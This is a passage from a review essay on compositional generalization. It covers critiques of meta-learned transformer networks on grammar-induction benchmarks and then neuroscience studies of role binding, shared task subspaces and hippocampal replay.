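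The method does well on the benchmark. Willkomm and colleagues trained their own copy of the network, which got 95.2% of 2,000 new commands right across 200 test grammars. An LSTM with an added memory got 87.8% right.

They then checked how new those grammars were. Leaving aside which word has which meaning, a grammar in this family consists of three function rules, such as "repeat the argument three times" or "reverse the two arguments". In 178 of the 200 test grammars, the network had already trained on the same combination of three rule forms. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and only one contained a form that was absent from training. (Woydt and colleagues had earlier counted 179 familiar combinations.)

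This overlap arises because the program that generates the grammars strongly favours short rules. In 60% of the function rules, the arguments appear only twice in total in the output. The 100,000 training grammars contain only 23,197 different combinations of rule forms.

The commands were also mostly simple. About three-quarters of the training queries used at most one function word, and the test queries were similar. The transformer got more than 99% right when a command had no function word or when its outermost function word applied to a single colour word. When the outermost function word joined two strings of any length, the transformer's accuracy fell to 74%.

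A high score on this benchmark therefore mostly reflects an ability to fit new words into familiar patterns. This is more than ordinary training achieved, because the network has to work out from the examples which pattern goes with each word. But a system that relied on stored, flexible templates would fail few of the benchmark's cases.

### Other commands in the same language

Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the language from the human experiment and changed only the queries. They used a version of the network trained on correct answers, without the human-like errors. Lake and Baroni had described this version as perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new commands and tested each one with every possible assignment of words to colours.

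The network got 51 of the commands right under every assignment, 24 under some assignments and 25 under none. Its perfect score on the ten original commands was misleading.

One of the commands the network failed on was very close to an original command. If we give the function words English names, the original was "B surround B after B thrice", where B is the colour word that the examples show only on its own. The network could answer that, but it answered "A surround B after B thrice" correctly, with B B B A B A, under only 46% of the assignments. Under another 24%, its answer fitted a different bracketing of the command, and under the remaining 30% it did not fit any bracketing.

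Lake suggested shuffling the study examples in case their fixed order had caused the problem. This raised accuracy to 64%, but the order of the examples does not affect what the words mean. Performance also depended on the colour of B, which should not happen with a rule that works for any colour. In the original order, the network was right 62% of the time when B was green and 16% when it was yellow.

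Woydt and colleagues argue that the network violates structure sensitivity, which means that it doesn't consistently respond to how the parts of a command fit together. One of their test grammars has a word, "around", that puts copies of the string before it on both sides of the single word after it. They tested commands like this one:

"dax thrice around fep lug"

The intended answer is RED RED RED BLUE RED RED RED GREEN, because "around" applies only to "fep". The network instead treated "fep lug" as a unit and put the REDs on both sides of it. This answer is wrong, but it follows from a different bracketing of the command. A similar command gave a more worrying result. Both bracketings of that command give the same colours, yet the network produced them in only six of ten attempts.

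In another grammar, the network confused a word that doubles its argument with one that triples it, and got only 41% of the answers right. The doubling word occurred in just one study example, which also contained the tripling word. That example was enough to tell the two words apart, because a colour followed by both words appeared six times in the answer.

Some of these errors are weaker evidence than they seem. Woydt and colleagues tested the version that had learned to imitate human errors and ran each query ten times. Willkomm and colleagues later found that sampling answers lowers this version's benchmark score from 95.7% to 83.8%, so we should expect a few odd answers. But random sampling can't explain why the grammar with the doubling word was among the three hardest for all five networks Willkomm and colleagues tested, including the one trained only on correct answers.

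Willkomm and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on the size of a rule's arguments. They taught the network a reversing word like zup and tested it on seven-word commands that all used the same rule. The network got 74% to 78% right when one of the two arguments was a single word, but only 36% to 51% when both were longer.

Longer commands were generally harder, even when the answer had no more than eight colours. Accuracy fell from 98% for two-word commands to 64.5% for eight-word commands, the longest in training. It was 16% for nine words and below 1% for ten.

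Extra examples could even make the network worse. A network trained with 15 study examples per episode got 88% of new commands right when given 25 examples, but only 41% when given 40. The added examples were consistent with the same grammar, but the longer input was unfamiliar, and this evidently hurt accuracy more than the extra evidence helped.

### New forms of rule

Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "thrice" with words that repeat a colour a different number of times, including some outside the trained range of two to eight. The network failed with one repetition and with nine. It couldn't copy the answer even when the query was identical to a study example.

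The transformer may have inferred the rule but failed with nine repetitions because it could not write nine colours. Willkomm and colleagues found that their transformer stops after eight colours with a probability of at least 98%, even when its answer is correct up to that point.

A function word that produces a single colour is better evidence, because the network can easily produce that answer. Willkomm and colleagues found that their networks mostly answered with two colours. Every function word in training had produced at least two, and the networks kept following this pattern even when the study examples contradicted it.

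Goodale and Mascarenhas found that accuracy declined as the number of repetitions rose from two to eight, in line with the rarity of the longer rules in training. But Willkomm and colleagues found accuracies above 93% throughout this range when a command contained only one function word. The original test also included commands with several function words, and replacing "thrice" with a higher number would make some of their answers longer than eight colours. These longer answers probably explain the decline better than the rarity of the rules does.

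Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network on grammars that left out rules of length four but included shorter and longer ones. The network couldn't reliably learn a fourfold rule from study examples. This failure is harder to dismiss than one on lengths outside the training range. Practising with three and five repetitions had not given the network a general concept of repeating something a certain number of times.

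Willkomm and colleagues designed a control to separate new combinations of familiar rule parts from changes to the form of a rule. All the rules below applied to single colour words, and study examples demonstrated the new rules equally often:

| Rule in the study examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A familiar two-argument form with a familiar output pattern | 96% (transformer), 90% (LSTM) |
| The same form with an output pattern that training had paired only with other forms | 95% (transformer), 89% (LSTM) |
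| A rule with one changed property, such as a function word at the start, a third argument or an argument that the output ignores | 13% to 45% (both networks) |

They conclude that the networks recombine familiar structures with new symbols but do not infer rules in general. The low scores in the last row support the second claim, though for some of the changed word orders the transformer reproduced only 68% to 69% of the study examples, so it had difficulty even before it had to generalise. In other cases it reproduced more than 90% of them and still did badly on new commands.

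The control is weaker evidence that the networks can recombine parts of rules. Its output patterns contain the arguments seven times, which leaves almost no room for arguments longer than one word. As Willkomm and colleagues point out, the examples for these rules look just like examples for rules from training. So the networks may not have had to combine anything new, even though the pairing was new in the hidden grammar.

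In training, each colour word stood for exactly one colour. For another test, Willkomm and colleagues made "dax" mean BLUE YELLOW and showed it only in longer commands, from which its meaning could be worked out. In their example, both networks copied the answers to every study example correctly but answered "dax" on its own with a single colour, so they had not extracted its two-colour meaning from the longer answers.

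### Correct parts and a wrong whole

The most surprising failure involves only familiar rules and lengths. Let zup reverse its two arguments, as before, and let kiki keep its arguments in order, so that "A kiki B" gives A B. Now consider this command, in a grammar where kiki applies before zup:

A zup B kiki C zup D

The correct answer is D B C A. "B kiki C" stays in order as B C, and the two zups move D to the front and A to the end.

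Willkomm and colleagues gave the transformer study examples of each word alone and of both words together in either order. They checked every grammar in the family to make sure the examples allowed only one answer. The transformer reproduced all the study examples and did well on new commands with one zup and one kiki.

They then tested the parts of the long command separately, using one query for the inner expression and another for the outer step with the correct inner result filled in. The transformer got both parts right in 98.8% of cases, but it never got the whole command right. About 80% of its answers were D C B A, which would be correct if kiki also reversed its arguments. In the mirror-image case, with two kikis around a zup, it got 2.6% of the whole commands right.

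The transformer scored 100% on commands of the same length with three zups, so length did not cause the failure. But those commands can be solved by listing all the colours backwards, without applying one rule to the output of another. Lake and Baroni's network that had trained only on correct answers failed in the same way, so the human-like errors in training were not responsible either.

This result fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint better than the failures with unfamiliar rules do. A system that applied zup and kiki as rules would not handle each step separately and then fail completely when the two were combined.

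It also suggests that writing out intermediate results would probably help here too, since the outer step worked when the inner result was in the input. Woydt and colleagues, who criticise MLC for training networks to answer in one go, similarly argue that a learner needs to check its guesses about the rules against the examples and correct them.

### From words to pictures

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied MLC to puzzles on a ten-by-ten grid. In each episode, an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a certain neighbour each determine one transformation. For example, L-shaped objects might move down, green objects might flip over, and objects with a grey neighbour might grow upwards.

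In each episode, the network receives six examples of single transformations and six that combine two. It must then predict what happens to an object whose features trigger all three. The transformations and the features that trigger them change from episode to episode, so the network has to infer them from the examples.

A transformer with 5.7 million weights solved 78% of the new puzzles in the main test and averaged 87% across four ways of splitting the data. Three general-purpose language models scored below 3%, but they are long out of date.

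The test puzzles were new in a fairly limited sense. Five kinds of transformation make ten possible sets of three. The network trained on eight of these sets and was tested on the other two. Each pair of transformations belongs to three of the ten sets, so the network must have practised every pair in at least one training set.

To find out what the network relied on, Mondorf and colleagues removed some of the study examples. Without the single transformations, accuracy on three-step puzzles fell from 87% to 75%. Without the two-step combinations, it fell to 21%, although the results varied widely between the four ways of dividing the data.

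Willkomm and colleagues see this as the same dependence on practised combinations they found with words. It fits the coverage principle, under which a learner can only swap fragments it has seen in shared contexts. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that building a three-step transformation directly from single steps is harder than extending a two-step one.

The two-step examples may also show which step comes first, which the single steps can't. The order can matter, because an object that grows to the left and then turns can end up different from one that turns first. The drop to 21% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network was reusing whole combinations, unless its training had already taught it a fixed order.

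### How far the replies go

Lake and Baroni conceded some of these failures in advance, saying that the network would not handle forms of generalisation it had not practised. That covers function words in new positions, words with three arguments and answers longer than eight colours. The results are fair evidence that the method is narrow, but they don't contradict what its inventors said about it.

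The concession doesn't cover the chain of zup and kiki, the effect of argument size, or the 49 commands that the network failed under some or all assignments of words to colours, because the rule forms in these cases were familiar. Long commands with several function words may have been rare in training, but if "resembling the training episodes" excludes rare arrangements of familiar rules, the claim that the network is systematic becomes much weaker.

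Another reply, from Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, is that people also depart from strict rules, so networks trained to behave symbolically may describe people better than purely symbolic models do. They accept that networks are still less compositional than people but think the gap is smaller than it has ever been.

The critics haven't ruled this out, because nobody has tested people on the new items. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and say it is up to MLC's supporters to run the tests. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that human performance on their new rule forms and chains is unknown. People got almost a fifth of the original commands wrong, so they might get some of the new ones wrong too. But that overall error rate doesn't make it likely that they would solve each part of a command almost every time but never the whole command.

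More varied training might also help, as Irie and Lake's argument implies, but the evidence is mixed. When Mondorf and colleagues allowed more directions of movement and more colours, their network still solved 88% of the puzzles. But when Goodale and Mascarenhas made all rule lengths from two to eight equally common, their network struggled to generalise at all. This may be because answers could have at most eight colours, so long rules left little room for complex arguments and the network got less practice at combining rules. A larger network probably wouldn't be enough, because doubling the width of Willkomm and colleagues' transformer improved its benchmark accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points.

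Goodale and Mascarenhas also mention that GPT-4, which had far broader training, got only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. That model is several generations old, so its score is poor evidence about what broad training can achieve today.

Even if wider training removed all the known failures, it might not provide the explanation of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that Lake and Baroni measure behaviour and never explain why their training should guarantee systematicity. Willkomm and colleagues add that practising the chain of zup and kiki would give the network one more familiar structure, which is different from the ability to derive the answer from the two rules.

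That last point can be tested by training networks on a wider range of chains, then giving them longer or differently mixed ones. If they succeed, the practice has taught them something about combining rules. If they still fail on arrangements that were missing from training, they have only learned more templates.

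## How the brain represents roles and reuses parts of tasks

Experiments on artificial networks depend on knowing exactly what each network has practised. Researchers can't control a person's history this closely, but they can teach people or animals something new and record the learners' brain activity as they use it. These recordings can show whether activity depends on an item's role, and whether the same activity recurs when a familiar part appears in a different sentence or task.

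### Who did what to whom

In 2015 Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene scanned 25 people as they read sentences such as "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog was chased by the man". They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity in small cubes of tissue, each with many thousands of neurons. The sentences combined four nouns with five verbs, and no noun appeared twice in a sentence, so there were 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 propositions.

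Frankland and Greene then used a decoder, a program that learns to read some variable from brain activity. They trained it on four of the verbs to identify the agent, who performs the action, or the patient, who undergoes it. They tested it on the fifth verb, so what it learned about the dog as agent from chasing and bumping had to carry over to, say, scratching. They found two neighbouring areas in the left superior temporal cortex, near the ear, one carrying information about the agent and the other about the patient. Harvard University's *How the brain builds new thoughts* (2015) compares this to the way computers represent variables whose values change. On this view, each role has its own register, and each new sentence overwrites its contents.

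According to Lalisse and Smolensky (2021), in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, the original effects were at most one percentage point above the 25% expected from guessing among four nouns. Effects this small are common in fMRI, but they make it hard to tell an area with no information about the patient from one with slightly too little to detect.

Lalisse and Smolensky therefore analysed the same data in another way. (Smolensky also proposed tensor products, in which roles can share the same units.) The original kind of decoder identifies the agent and treats the patient as noise, whereas theirs predicts the activity for the whole sentence. To identify the agent of "the man chased the dog", it is given the dog as the patient and finds which of the four nouns, as agent, makes the predicted activity best match the scan. If the agent area held no information about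 patients, including the dog should not help.

| Area | Noun to identify | Other noun ignored | Other noun included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent area | agent | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| Agent area | patient | 25.6% | 26.3% |
| Patient area | agent | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Patient area | patient | 26.5% | 27.3% |

Including the other noun gave a higher score every time, and the gain was statistically significant for the patient role in both areas. Lalisse and Smolensky conclude that both areas carry information about both roles in overlapping patterns, which doesn't fit the idea that each role has a separate register.

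The reanalysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. Its results could also come from an area that registers the nouns without their roles, because a decoder given the dog as the patient only has to identify the other noun in the sentence. To check this, Lalisse and Smolensky used the patterns for patients to identify agents. With both areas combined, this worked almost as well as using the patterns for agents (25.9% against 26.1%). Using the patterns for agents to identify patients failed (25.1% against 27.1%). Lalisse and Smolensky call the evidence that these patterns depend on roles equivocal.

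Other evidence that roles matter doesn't depend on this decoder. The 2015 study also found that part of the left superior temporal cortex distinguishes sentences made of the same words, such as "the dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog". In Wang, Cherkassky and colleagues' *Identifying thematic roles from neural representations measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging*, people watched videos instead of reading, and the brain activity for a rabbit differed depending on whether the rabbit punched the monkey or the monkey punched it.

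Studies of brain damage can show that an area is needed. *Distinct neural correlates of morphosyntactic and thematic comprehension processes in aphasia* tested 33 people who had language problems after a stroke. They did badly at matching simple sentences to pictures when the wrong picture differed in grammar or in who did what, but performed normally when it differed in the meaning of a word. *The Neurofunctional Correlates of Morphosyntactic and Thematic Impairments in Aphasia* reviews 25 experiments on people with a selective problem in assigning roles. In 19 of those experiments, the damage included the superior temporal gyrus. Strokes damage large areas, so these studies can't confirm the location of two small neighbouring ones, but they show that people can lose the ability to work out who did what while still understanding the words.

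### Roles for one verb and roles for all verbs

A role can be broad or narrow. In "the woman chased the dog", the woman is an agent, as she would be if she had bumped or attacked the dog. She is also a chaser, a role that only this verb provides. Narrow roles keep details that broad ones lose, such as how different a woman looks when she is chasing something and when she is climbing. But a learner with only narrow roles could not apply what it knows about "chase" to "scratch".

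We often can't tell from behaviour whether people are using general roles, such as agent and patient, or roles specific to one verb, such as "pusher" and "pushed". *Thematic roles* describes an experiment in which adults saw pictures of events, such as a girl pushing a boy, for as little as 37 milliseconds. They could tell better than chance who was acting on whom, but they could have done so using only the verb-specific roles.

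Frankland and Greene (2020), in *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, looked for both kinds of role in the brain. They analysed scans of 48 people reading 240 sentences, such as "the moose surprised the crow". The sentences covered every combination of six animals and eight verbs in which the two animals differ (6 × 8 × 5). Web searches had found no earlier use of any of the sentences, and each person read each proposition only once.

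Instead of reading the sentence from the scan, the researchers predicted the scan from the sentence. They fitted three models to 200 sentences and tested each on the other 40:

- The noun model had six terms, one for each animal, and ignored roles.
- The broad model had 24 terms, such as "moose as agent", which applied to several verbs.
- The narrow model had 96 terms, such as "moose as surpriser".

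The broad model best predicted activity in the left superior temporal cortex, and the narrow model best predicted activity in an area at the front of the prefrontal cortex. In part of the hippocampus, activity was especially different between sentences that shared a narrow role, perhaps because similar events are the easiest to confuse in memory.

The verbs also let Frankland and Greene separate meaning from grammar. The hawk is the grammatical subject of both "the hawk frightened the moose" and "the hawk noticed the moose", but the moose has the experience in the first sentence and the hawk has it in the second. Activity in the superior temporal cortex varied with who caused the experience and who had it, and a model based on subjects and objects did not predict that activity.

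This is fairly good evidence that the brain reuses something more general than whole sentences, but it doesn't show that the brain builds "moose as agent" by combining "moose" with the role of agent. The models gave every pairing its own term and fitted these terms to sentences in which the pairing occurred, so they would have fitted just as well if the brain had a separate, unrelated code for every pairing. McCoy and colleagues dealt with this problem in artificial networks by leaving some pairings out when they fitted their formula, and researchers could do the same with brain scans.

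The sentences tested only one kind of novelty. All 240 had two animals and a verb, in the active or passive voice, and none contained another sentence. A reader could have understood every one using only the template "noun verb noun" and its passive counterpart.

### Structure in one place and content in another

Randall O'Reilly and colleagues propose a larger-scale division between structure and content. They think pathways through the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, encode the structure of space, events and tasks, while pathways through the temporal cortex encode content, such as particular people, places and things. In their account, the hippocampus then joins the two in memories of specific episodes.

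The proposal extends the well-established finding that, in vision, the parietal pathway deals mainly with where things are and the temporal pathway with what they are. If the parietal cortex represents "a is inside b" without representing what a and b are, the same activity can represent that relation between any two objects. O'Reilly and colleagues borrow Pylyshyn's idea that attention has about four "fingers" that can each point to an object regardless of what it is. They suggest that similar pointers could mark the giver, the recipient and the gift in an act of giving.

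A neural network by Jacob Russin and colleagues shows why such a division might help. It learned commands like those in SCAN using two pathways. One processed each word without any information about its neighbours. The other had access to the order of the words, but it could affect the answer only by directing attention to items in the first pathway, so it couldn't learn a rule like "after this pattern, write WALK". The network did much better than ordinary ones on commands like "jump twice" when it had seen "jump" only by itself in training.

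That is a new filler in a familiar pattern, where separating structure from content should help most. The separation helps less when the structure is unfamiliar, because the structural pathway still has to learn it.

The evidence on roles only partly fits the proposed anatomy. O'Reilly and colleagues associate the angular gyrus, a parietal area, with the structure of events, but it was damaged in 11 of the 25 experiments in the review of brain damage. The superior temporal gyrus was damaged in 19, and Frankland and Greene's areas for agents and patients are also in the temporal lobe. The brain may well separate structure from content without dividing them between the parietal and temporal lobes. O'Reilly and colleagues also stress that the two must interact, since a reader needs to know something about flies and bananas to work out the grammar of "fruit flies like a banana".

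### Three tasks with shared parts

Brain scans average over too many neurons to show how a neural code works in detail. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded from individual neurons in two monkeys that switched between three tasks. On each trial, the monkey saw a coloured shape and answered by looking at one of four targets. The shapes ranged from a "bunny" to a "tee" and the colours from red to green.

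| Task | What the monkey judges | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | shape | bunny: upper left; tee: lower right |
| C1 | colour | green: upper left; red: lower right |
| C2 | colour | green: lower left; red: upper right |

The letter gives the relevant feature and the number gives the pair of targets, which the researchers call an axis. C1 therefore combines the colour judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1.

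The monkeys did one task for a block of trials, and the task changed once they were getting about 70% right. They got no cue about which task came next. The axis changed with every block, so after S1 or C1 the next task was always C2, and the monkeys recognised it almost at once. After C2, they had to work out from their rewards whether they were doing S1 or C1, because most stimuli required different answers in the two tasks. For a red bunny, for example, the correct answer was upper left in S1 and lower right in C1.

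The researchers recorded from 1,081 neurons in five brain areas, including 480 in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. They mainly wanted to know whether the brain represents colour the same way in C1 and C2 or learns a separate code for each task.

### Testing a decoder on another task

Their method was to train a decoder on one task and test it on another. A simple example with two neurons shows why this is informative. The numbers are firing rates:

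| | Red | Green | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task C2 | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 6 for red, −6 for green |
| Task C1, if the code is shared | 9, 4 | 4, 9 | 5 for red, −5 for green |
| Task C1, if the code is separate | 8, 8 | 2, 2 | 0 for both |

A decoder trained on C2 learns to subtract the second rate from the first and to answer "red" if the result is positive. If the code is shared, the same rule works in C1, even though the firing rates have changed. If the code is separate, the rule fails, although a new decoder trained on C1 could still read the colour by adding the two rates. Success on the other task therefore shows that colour information lies along a similar direction in the neurons' joint activity in both tasks, not just that it is present. The researchers call this a shared subspace.

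In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained on colour in task C2 could also read colour in task C1, and vice versa. Eye movements can't explain this, because red called for a different movement in each task. A decoder trained on movement direction in S1 could also read it in C1.

Transfer of the colour code between tasks was weaker in the parietal cortex and two other cortical areas, and the researchers found none in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, even though all four areas carried information about colour. Seeing the same colours in both tasks therefore does not automatically produce a shared code. Codes for movement were shared between tasks in all five areas.

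Above-chance decoding shows that two codes overlap, but not that they are identical. While the monkeys were discovering that they were in a C1 block, the colour decoder's accuracy rose from 64% to 69% (chance is 50%).

### How colour leads to the right movement

If red produces much the same activity in C1 and C2, something else must determine whether the monkey looks to the lower right or the upper right.

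Tafazoli and colleagues found that in C1, information appeared in the shared colour subspace about 63 milliseconds before it appeared in the shared movement subspace. On C1 trials with a stronger colour signal, the later signal for movement along axis 1 was also stronger, but the signal for axis 2 was not. In C2, the axis 2 signal was stronger and the axis 1 signal was not. The colour signal seems to feed into a different movement subspace depending on the task.

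To find out what selects the route, the researchers trained another decoder to tell S1 from C1 using activity from before the stimulus appeared. There was no colour, shape or answer to decode yet, so the decoder had to rely on information the brain carried over from earlier trials. The researchers interpret this information as the monkey's belief about the current task.

The monkeys' belief about which task they were doing changed more slowly than the task itself. When a monkey had done S1, then C2 and then C1, the decoder slightly favoured S1 at first, as if the monkey expected the earlier task to return. It identified C1 correctly only 42% of the time around trial 40 and 54% around trial 110. Over the same period, the colour signal became stronger and the shape signal faded. When the block before C2 had also been C1, the decoder was already right 67% of the time by trial 40.

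So the belief appears to strengthen the brain's representation of the relevant feature and weaken that of the other. The choice between the two axes changed much faster, within about three to six trials, about as quickly as the monkeys themselves noticed the change.

These are correlations between signals. Nobody artificially strengthened the belief signal to see whether the monkey would switch tasks. Patching makes such experiments possible in language models. A similar experiment in the brain would provide much stronger evidence that the belief selects the route.

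### Reuse without a new combination

The two monkeys trained on all three tasks, one for 36 months and the other for 60, and the recordings began only once they could complete several blocks a day. The study therefore shows that a brain reuses parts across tasks it knows well, but not that reuse allows it to perform a new combination. Tafazoli and colleagues leave to future work whether reuse speeds up the learning of new tasks.

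A learner that stored the three tasks separately would have behaved just as well. The recordings matter because they show shared subspaces, which are evidence against entirely separate storage. But shared subspaces are also fully consistent with a learner that fills in a template. The tasks all follow the pattern "judge this feature, answer on this axis". Each of the two slots has two possible fillers, which makes four possible tasks, and the monkeys learned three of them.

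The obvious test would be the fourth task, in which the monkey judges shape and answers on axis 2. The monkey would still need some feedback, because the parts don't fully determine the answers. In S1, a bunny meant upper left, which is on the same side as lower left but at the same height as upper right, so either answer on axis 2 could be correct. A monkey that reused its parts should need only a few rewards to learn which one is, far fewer than a monkey learning from scratch. The monkeys faced a similar problem when they learned C1, the last of the three tasks, but that was before the recordings.

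Researchers have also looked for reusable parts in actions. *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* (2026) is about discrete units that the brain might recombine into new actions. Neuroscience News reports that the researchers located this ability in the ventral premotor cortex, a frontal area involved in planning movements.

### New combinations of shape and colour

Studies have tested people on combinations they had not practised. In *Neural Mechanism of Compositional Generalization* (Liang, Klein-Flugge and Summerfield, 2025) and the full study that followed in 2026, people looked for treasure on a map. A symbol's shape determined one coordinate and its colour the other. If a crab means the third column and cyan means the second row, the treasure for a cyan crab is where that column and row cross. People learned the locations for some symbols with feedback,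 then had to find the locations for others without it.

Of the 56 participants in the 2025 report, 41 worked out the rules well enough to locate the new symbols and 15 did not. That is a high failure rate for a task that only requires filling two slots, and it is relevant when judging a network that fails to generalise. The brain analyses focused on the people who succeeded.

The full study, Liang, Glitz and colleagues' *Distinct roles of hippocampus and neocortex in symbolic compositional generalization*, asked whether the activity for a new symbol is the sum of activity for its parts:

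activity(cyan crab) ≈ activity(cyan) + activity(crab).

The researchers could predict the activity for new symbols by adding up signals for familiar ones in three areas: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the frontal lobe), the posterior parietal cortex and the primary visual cortex.

This is less surprising than it sounds in the parietal and visual areas, because their activity was arranged like the map on which people gave their answers. Positions on a map add up by definition, so (3, 2) is (3, 0) + (0, 2). An area that represented only where the person was about to respond would therefore pass the test without combining anything. The prefrontal result is more informative because that area's code was not arranged like the map.

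The hippocampus kept the individual features easy to tell apart. According to the 2025 report, it also represented the two rules in parallel, so that the change in activity across the range of shapes resembled the change across the range of colours. This could be a general code for "further along the range", which would let the brain use one piece of knowledge for both rules.

A template filler would have solved every new symbol, because the pattern "column from shape, row from colour" never changed. The two rules can be applied in either order, because neither depends on the other's result. Each feature also has only one possible role, since a crab can only be a shape. Plain addition is therefore enough here. In "John saw Mary", either person could be the subject, so adding John to Mary would not show who saw whom. The experiment therefore shows how a brain may combine parts that each have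 only one possible role, which is a simpler problem than binding.

### New words from known parts

*Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network* (Zheng, Garvert and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which the order of word parts matters. Dutch speakers learned 30 invented words that joined a real word to a nonsense syllable. At the end of a word, "kla" meant "the opposite", so "good-kla" meant "bad", but at the beginning it meant "a young version of". The participants had to work out these rules from the examples.

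In the scanner, the 30 people in the final analysis saw words they had not learned. "Short-kla" should mean "long", while "kla-short" would mean a young version of short, which makes little sense. After each of these, they saw the real word "long", and on some trials they had to judge whether the two meant the same. They said yes 91% of the time after "short-kla" and 24% of the time after "kla-short", so they had mostly learned what "kla" does in each position.

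To find where the brain represents the rules, the researchers compared brain activity for pairs of words. Activity for "short-kla" should resemble activity for "happy-kla" in an area that codes the rule, because both words are formed by taking an opposite. In an area that codes the new meaning, it should be closer to activity for "small-kla", since "long" is more like "big" than like "sad".

The rules showed up on both sides of the brain, in frontal and parietal areas associated with the control of behaviour. The new meanings showed up in language areas on the left, including the inferior frontal cortex, while people were still looking at the invented word. The meaning of the original word, such as "short", did not explain this.

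In both findings, the areas might be responding to the syllable itself rather than to what it does, because words that share a rule also share the same letters in the same place. Zheng and colleagues think this unlikely, because similarity in appearance usually affects visual areas. Repetition is another problem, because "short-kla" appeared three times and "long" followed it each time. By the second time, people could have been remembering "long" instead of working it out.

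The researchers had preregistered a different prediction, that the rules would involve the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex. Earlier work had linked these regions to how people combine visual building blocks, and hippocampal replay may play a part in that process. The researchers found the rules represented in a medial prefrontal area, but found neither rules nor meanings in the hippocampus. The hippocampal signal was noisy, so this is only weak evidence that the hippocampus isn't involved.

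Zheng and colleagues suggest that the brain uses the hippocampus for knowledge it can lay out like a map, and frontoparietal areas for rules such as "if kla comes at the end, reverse the meaning". That would explain why Liang and colleagues found the hippocampus involved in a task about columns and rows. But it is an explanation after the fact, and the two studies differ in many other ways.

Here too, the pattern "x-kla means the opposite of x" was familiar and only the filler, x, was new. A mechanism that only moved blocks around would have failed, because the task also requires knowing that the opposite of short is long. A stored template combined with ordinary vocabulary would be enough. The researchers introduce their study with "un-reject-able-ish", which has several layers, but their test words had only one. A word like "short-kla-kla", the opposite of the opposite of short, would have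 required people to apply the rule to its own output.

### New pairs of tasks

In *Neural traces of composite tasks in complex task representation*, Lee, Hazeltine and Jiang (2026) found signs that new combinations depend on which parts people have previously used together. Forty people learned six simple tasks, A to F, each of which involved checking a picture for one feature. They then practised pairs of these tasks, deciding whether exactly one of two features was present.

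They practised AB, BC, DE and EF. In two of the new pairs, AC and DF, both parts had been practised with the same partner (B for A and C, E for D and F). The parts of the other two, AD and CF, had no practised partner in common. A template filler with the rule "exactly one of x and y" should treat all four new pairs alike, because their parts were equally familiar.

People scored above chance (50%) on the new pairs from the first block, getting 79% right when the parts had shared a partner and 75% when they had not. That difference in accuracy wasn't reliable, but people sped up more quickly on pairs like AC, by about 3.1 milliseconds per trial compared with 2.1. The difference in speed-up was barely significant (p = 0.049), although the same research group had found it in an earlier experiment.

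Scalp EEG recordings suggest a reason. While people were doing AC, a decoder detected traces of B, even though B had no part in the task. The traces were stronger in people who had a larger learning advantage. A system that built AC only from A, C and the rule would not need to activate B, so this looks more like the coverage principle than a rule that accepts any filler. Under the coverage principle, a learner treats two fragments as interchangeable because it has met them in the same context.

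## Replay and the assembly of new combinations

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people reactivated an old task while doing a new one. This shows which parts come to mind together, but not how the brain arranges them. The brain may arrange them through replay, in which its activity runs rapidly through a series of places, objects or steps.

### From remembered paths to new ones

Neuroscientists discovered replay in rodents. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs down a corridor, its place cells fire one after another. When it rests, the same cells sometimes fire again in the same order, but much faster. Many of these sequences coincide with brief high-frequency oscillations called sharp-wave ripples. In early theories, replay was a form of rehearsal that helps the brain store memories.

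Rehearsal can't explain some later findings about replay. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats always ran up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turned left or right at the top. Their replay included paths straight across the top, which they had never run. In another experiment, rats searched an open arena for food and then returned to a home location that changed every day. Replay traced the route they were about to take, even if they had never taken it. When experimenters dropped food in a part of a maze that rats could see but not reach, replay later covered that part too.

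Replay can produce a new path without anything like a rule. The two arms of the T meet at the junction, so a process that keeps moving to a neighbouring place will sometimes cross from one arm to the other. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* (Diekmann, Cheng and Piray, 2023) proposes roughly this kind of process. The model selects each next experience at random, with odds that depend on how strongly the experience is stored, how similar it is to the current one and whether it has just been replayed. Joining known paths is therefore weak evidence for composition in the sense that matters for language.

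### A sequence of labelled items

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues think replay can do more, especially in people. In their theory, a fast sequence lists several items, each accompanied by a second signal that gives its role. Suppose you know that your laptop contains a processor and that the processor draws 30 watts. A sequence that brought these items together, each with its role, would let your brain infer that the laptop draws at least 30 watts.

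In most other theories, a replay sequence predicts states that would follow one another in the world. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues drop this restriction, so the items can stand in any relation, such as that of a processor to a laptop. Activating the items one at a time also keeps them distinct, much as speakers say words in turn.

The theory requires role signals that stay the same when the items change, and one experiment on mice may have found a simple example. The mice ran four laps of a track for each reward, and some hippocampal cells fired at a particular place on only one of the laps. In a second maze that looked different, these cells fired at a different place but on the same lap. The brain may therefore have a signal for "third lap" that it can combine with any surroundings. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues would like to find signals for roles such as "verb" or "if", but so far there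 is little evidence of signals for roles other than positions in a space or a series.

### Finding a sequence from outside the head

Most human studies of replay use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans*, set out the usual method:

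1. People look at each picture many times in random order. The researchers train a decoder to recognise the activity that each picture evokes, typically about 200 milliseconds after it appears.
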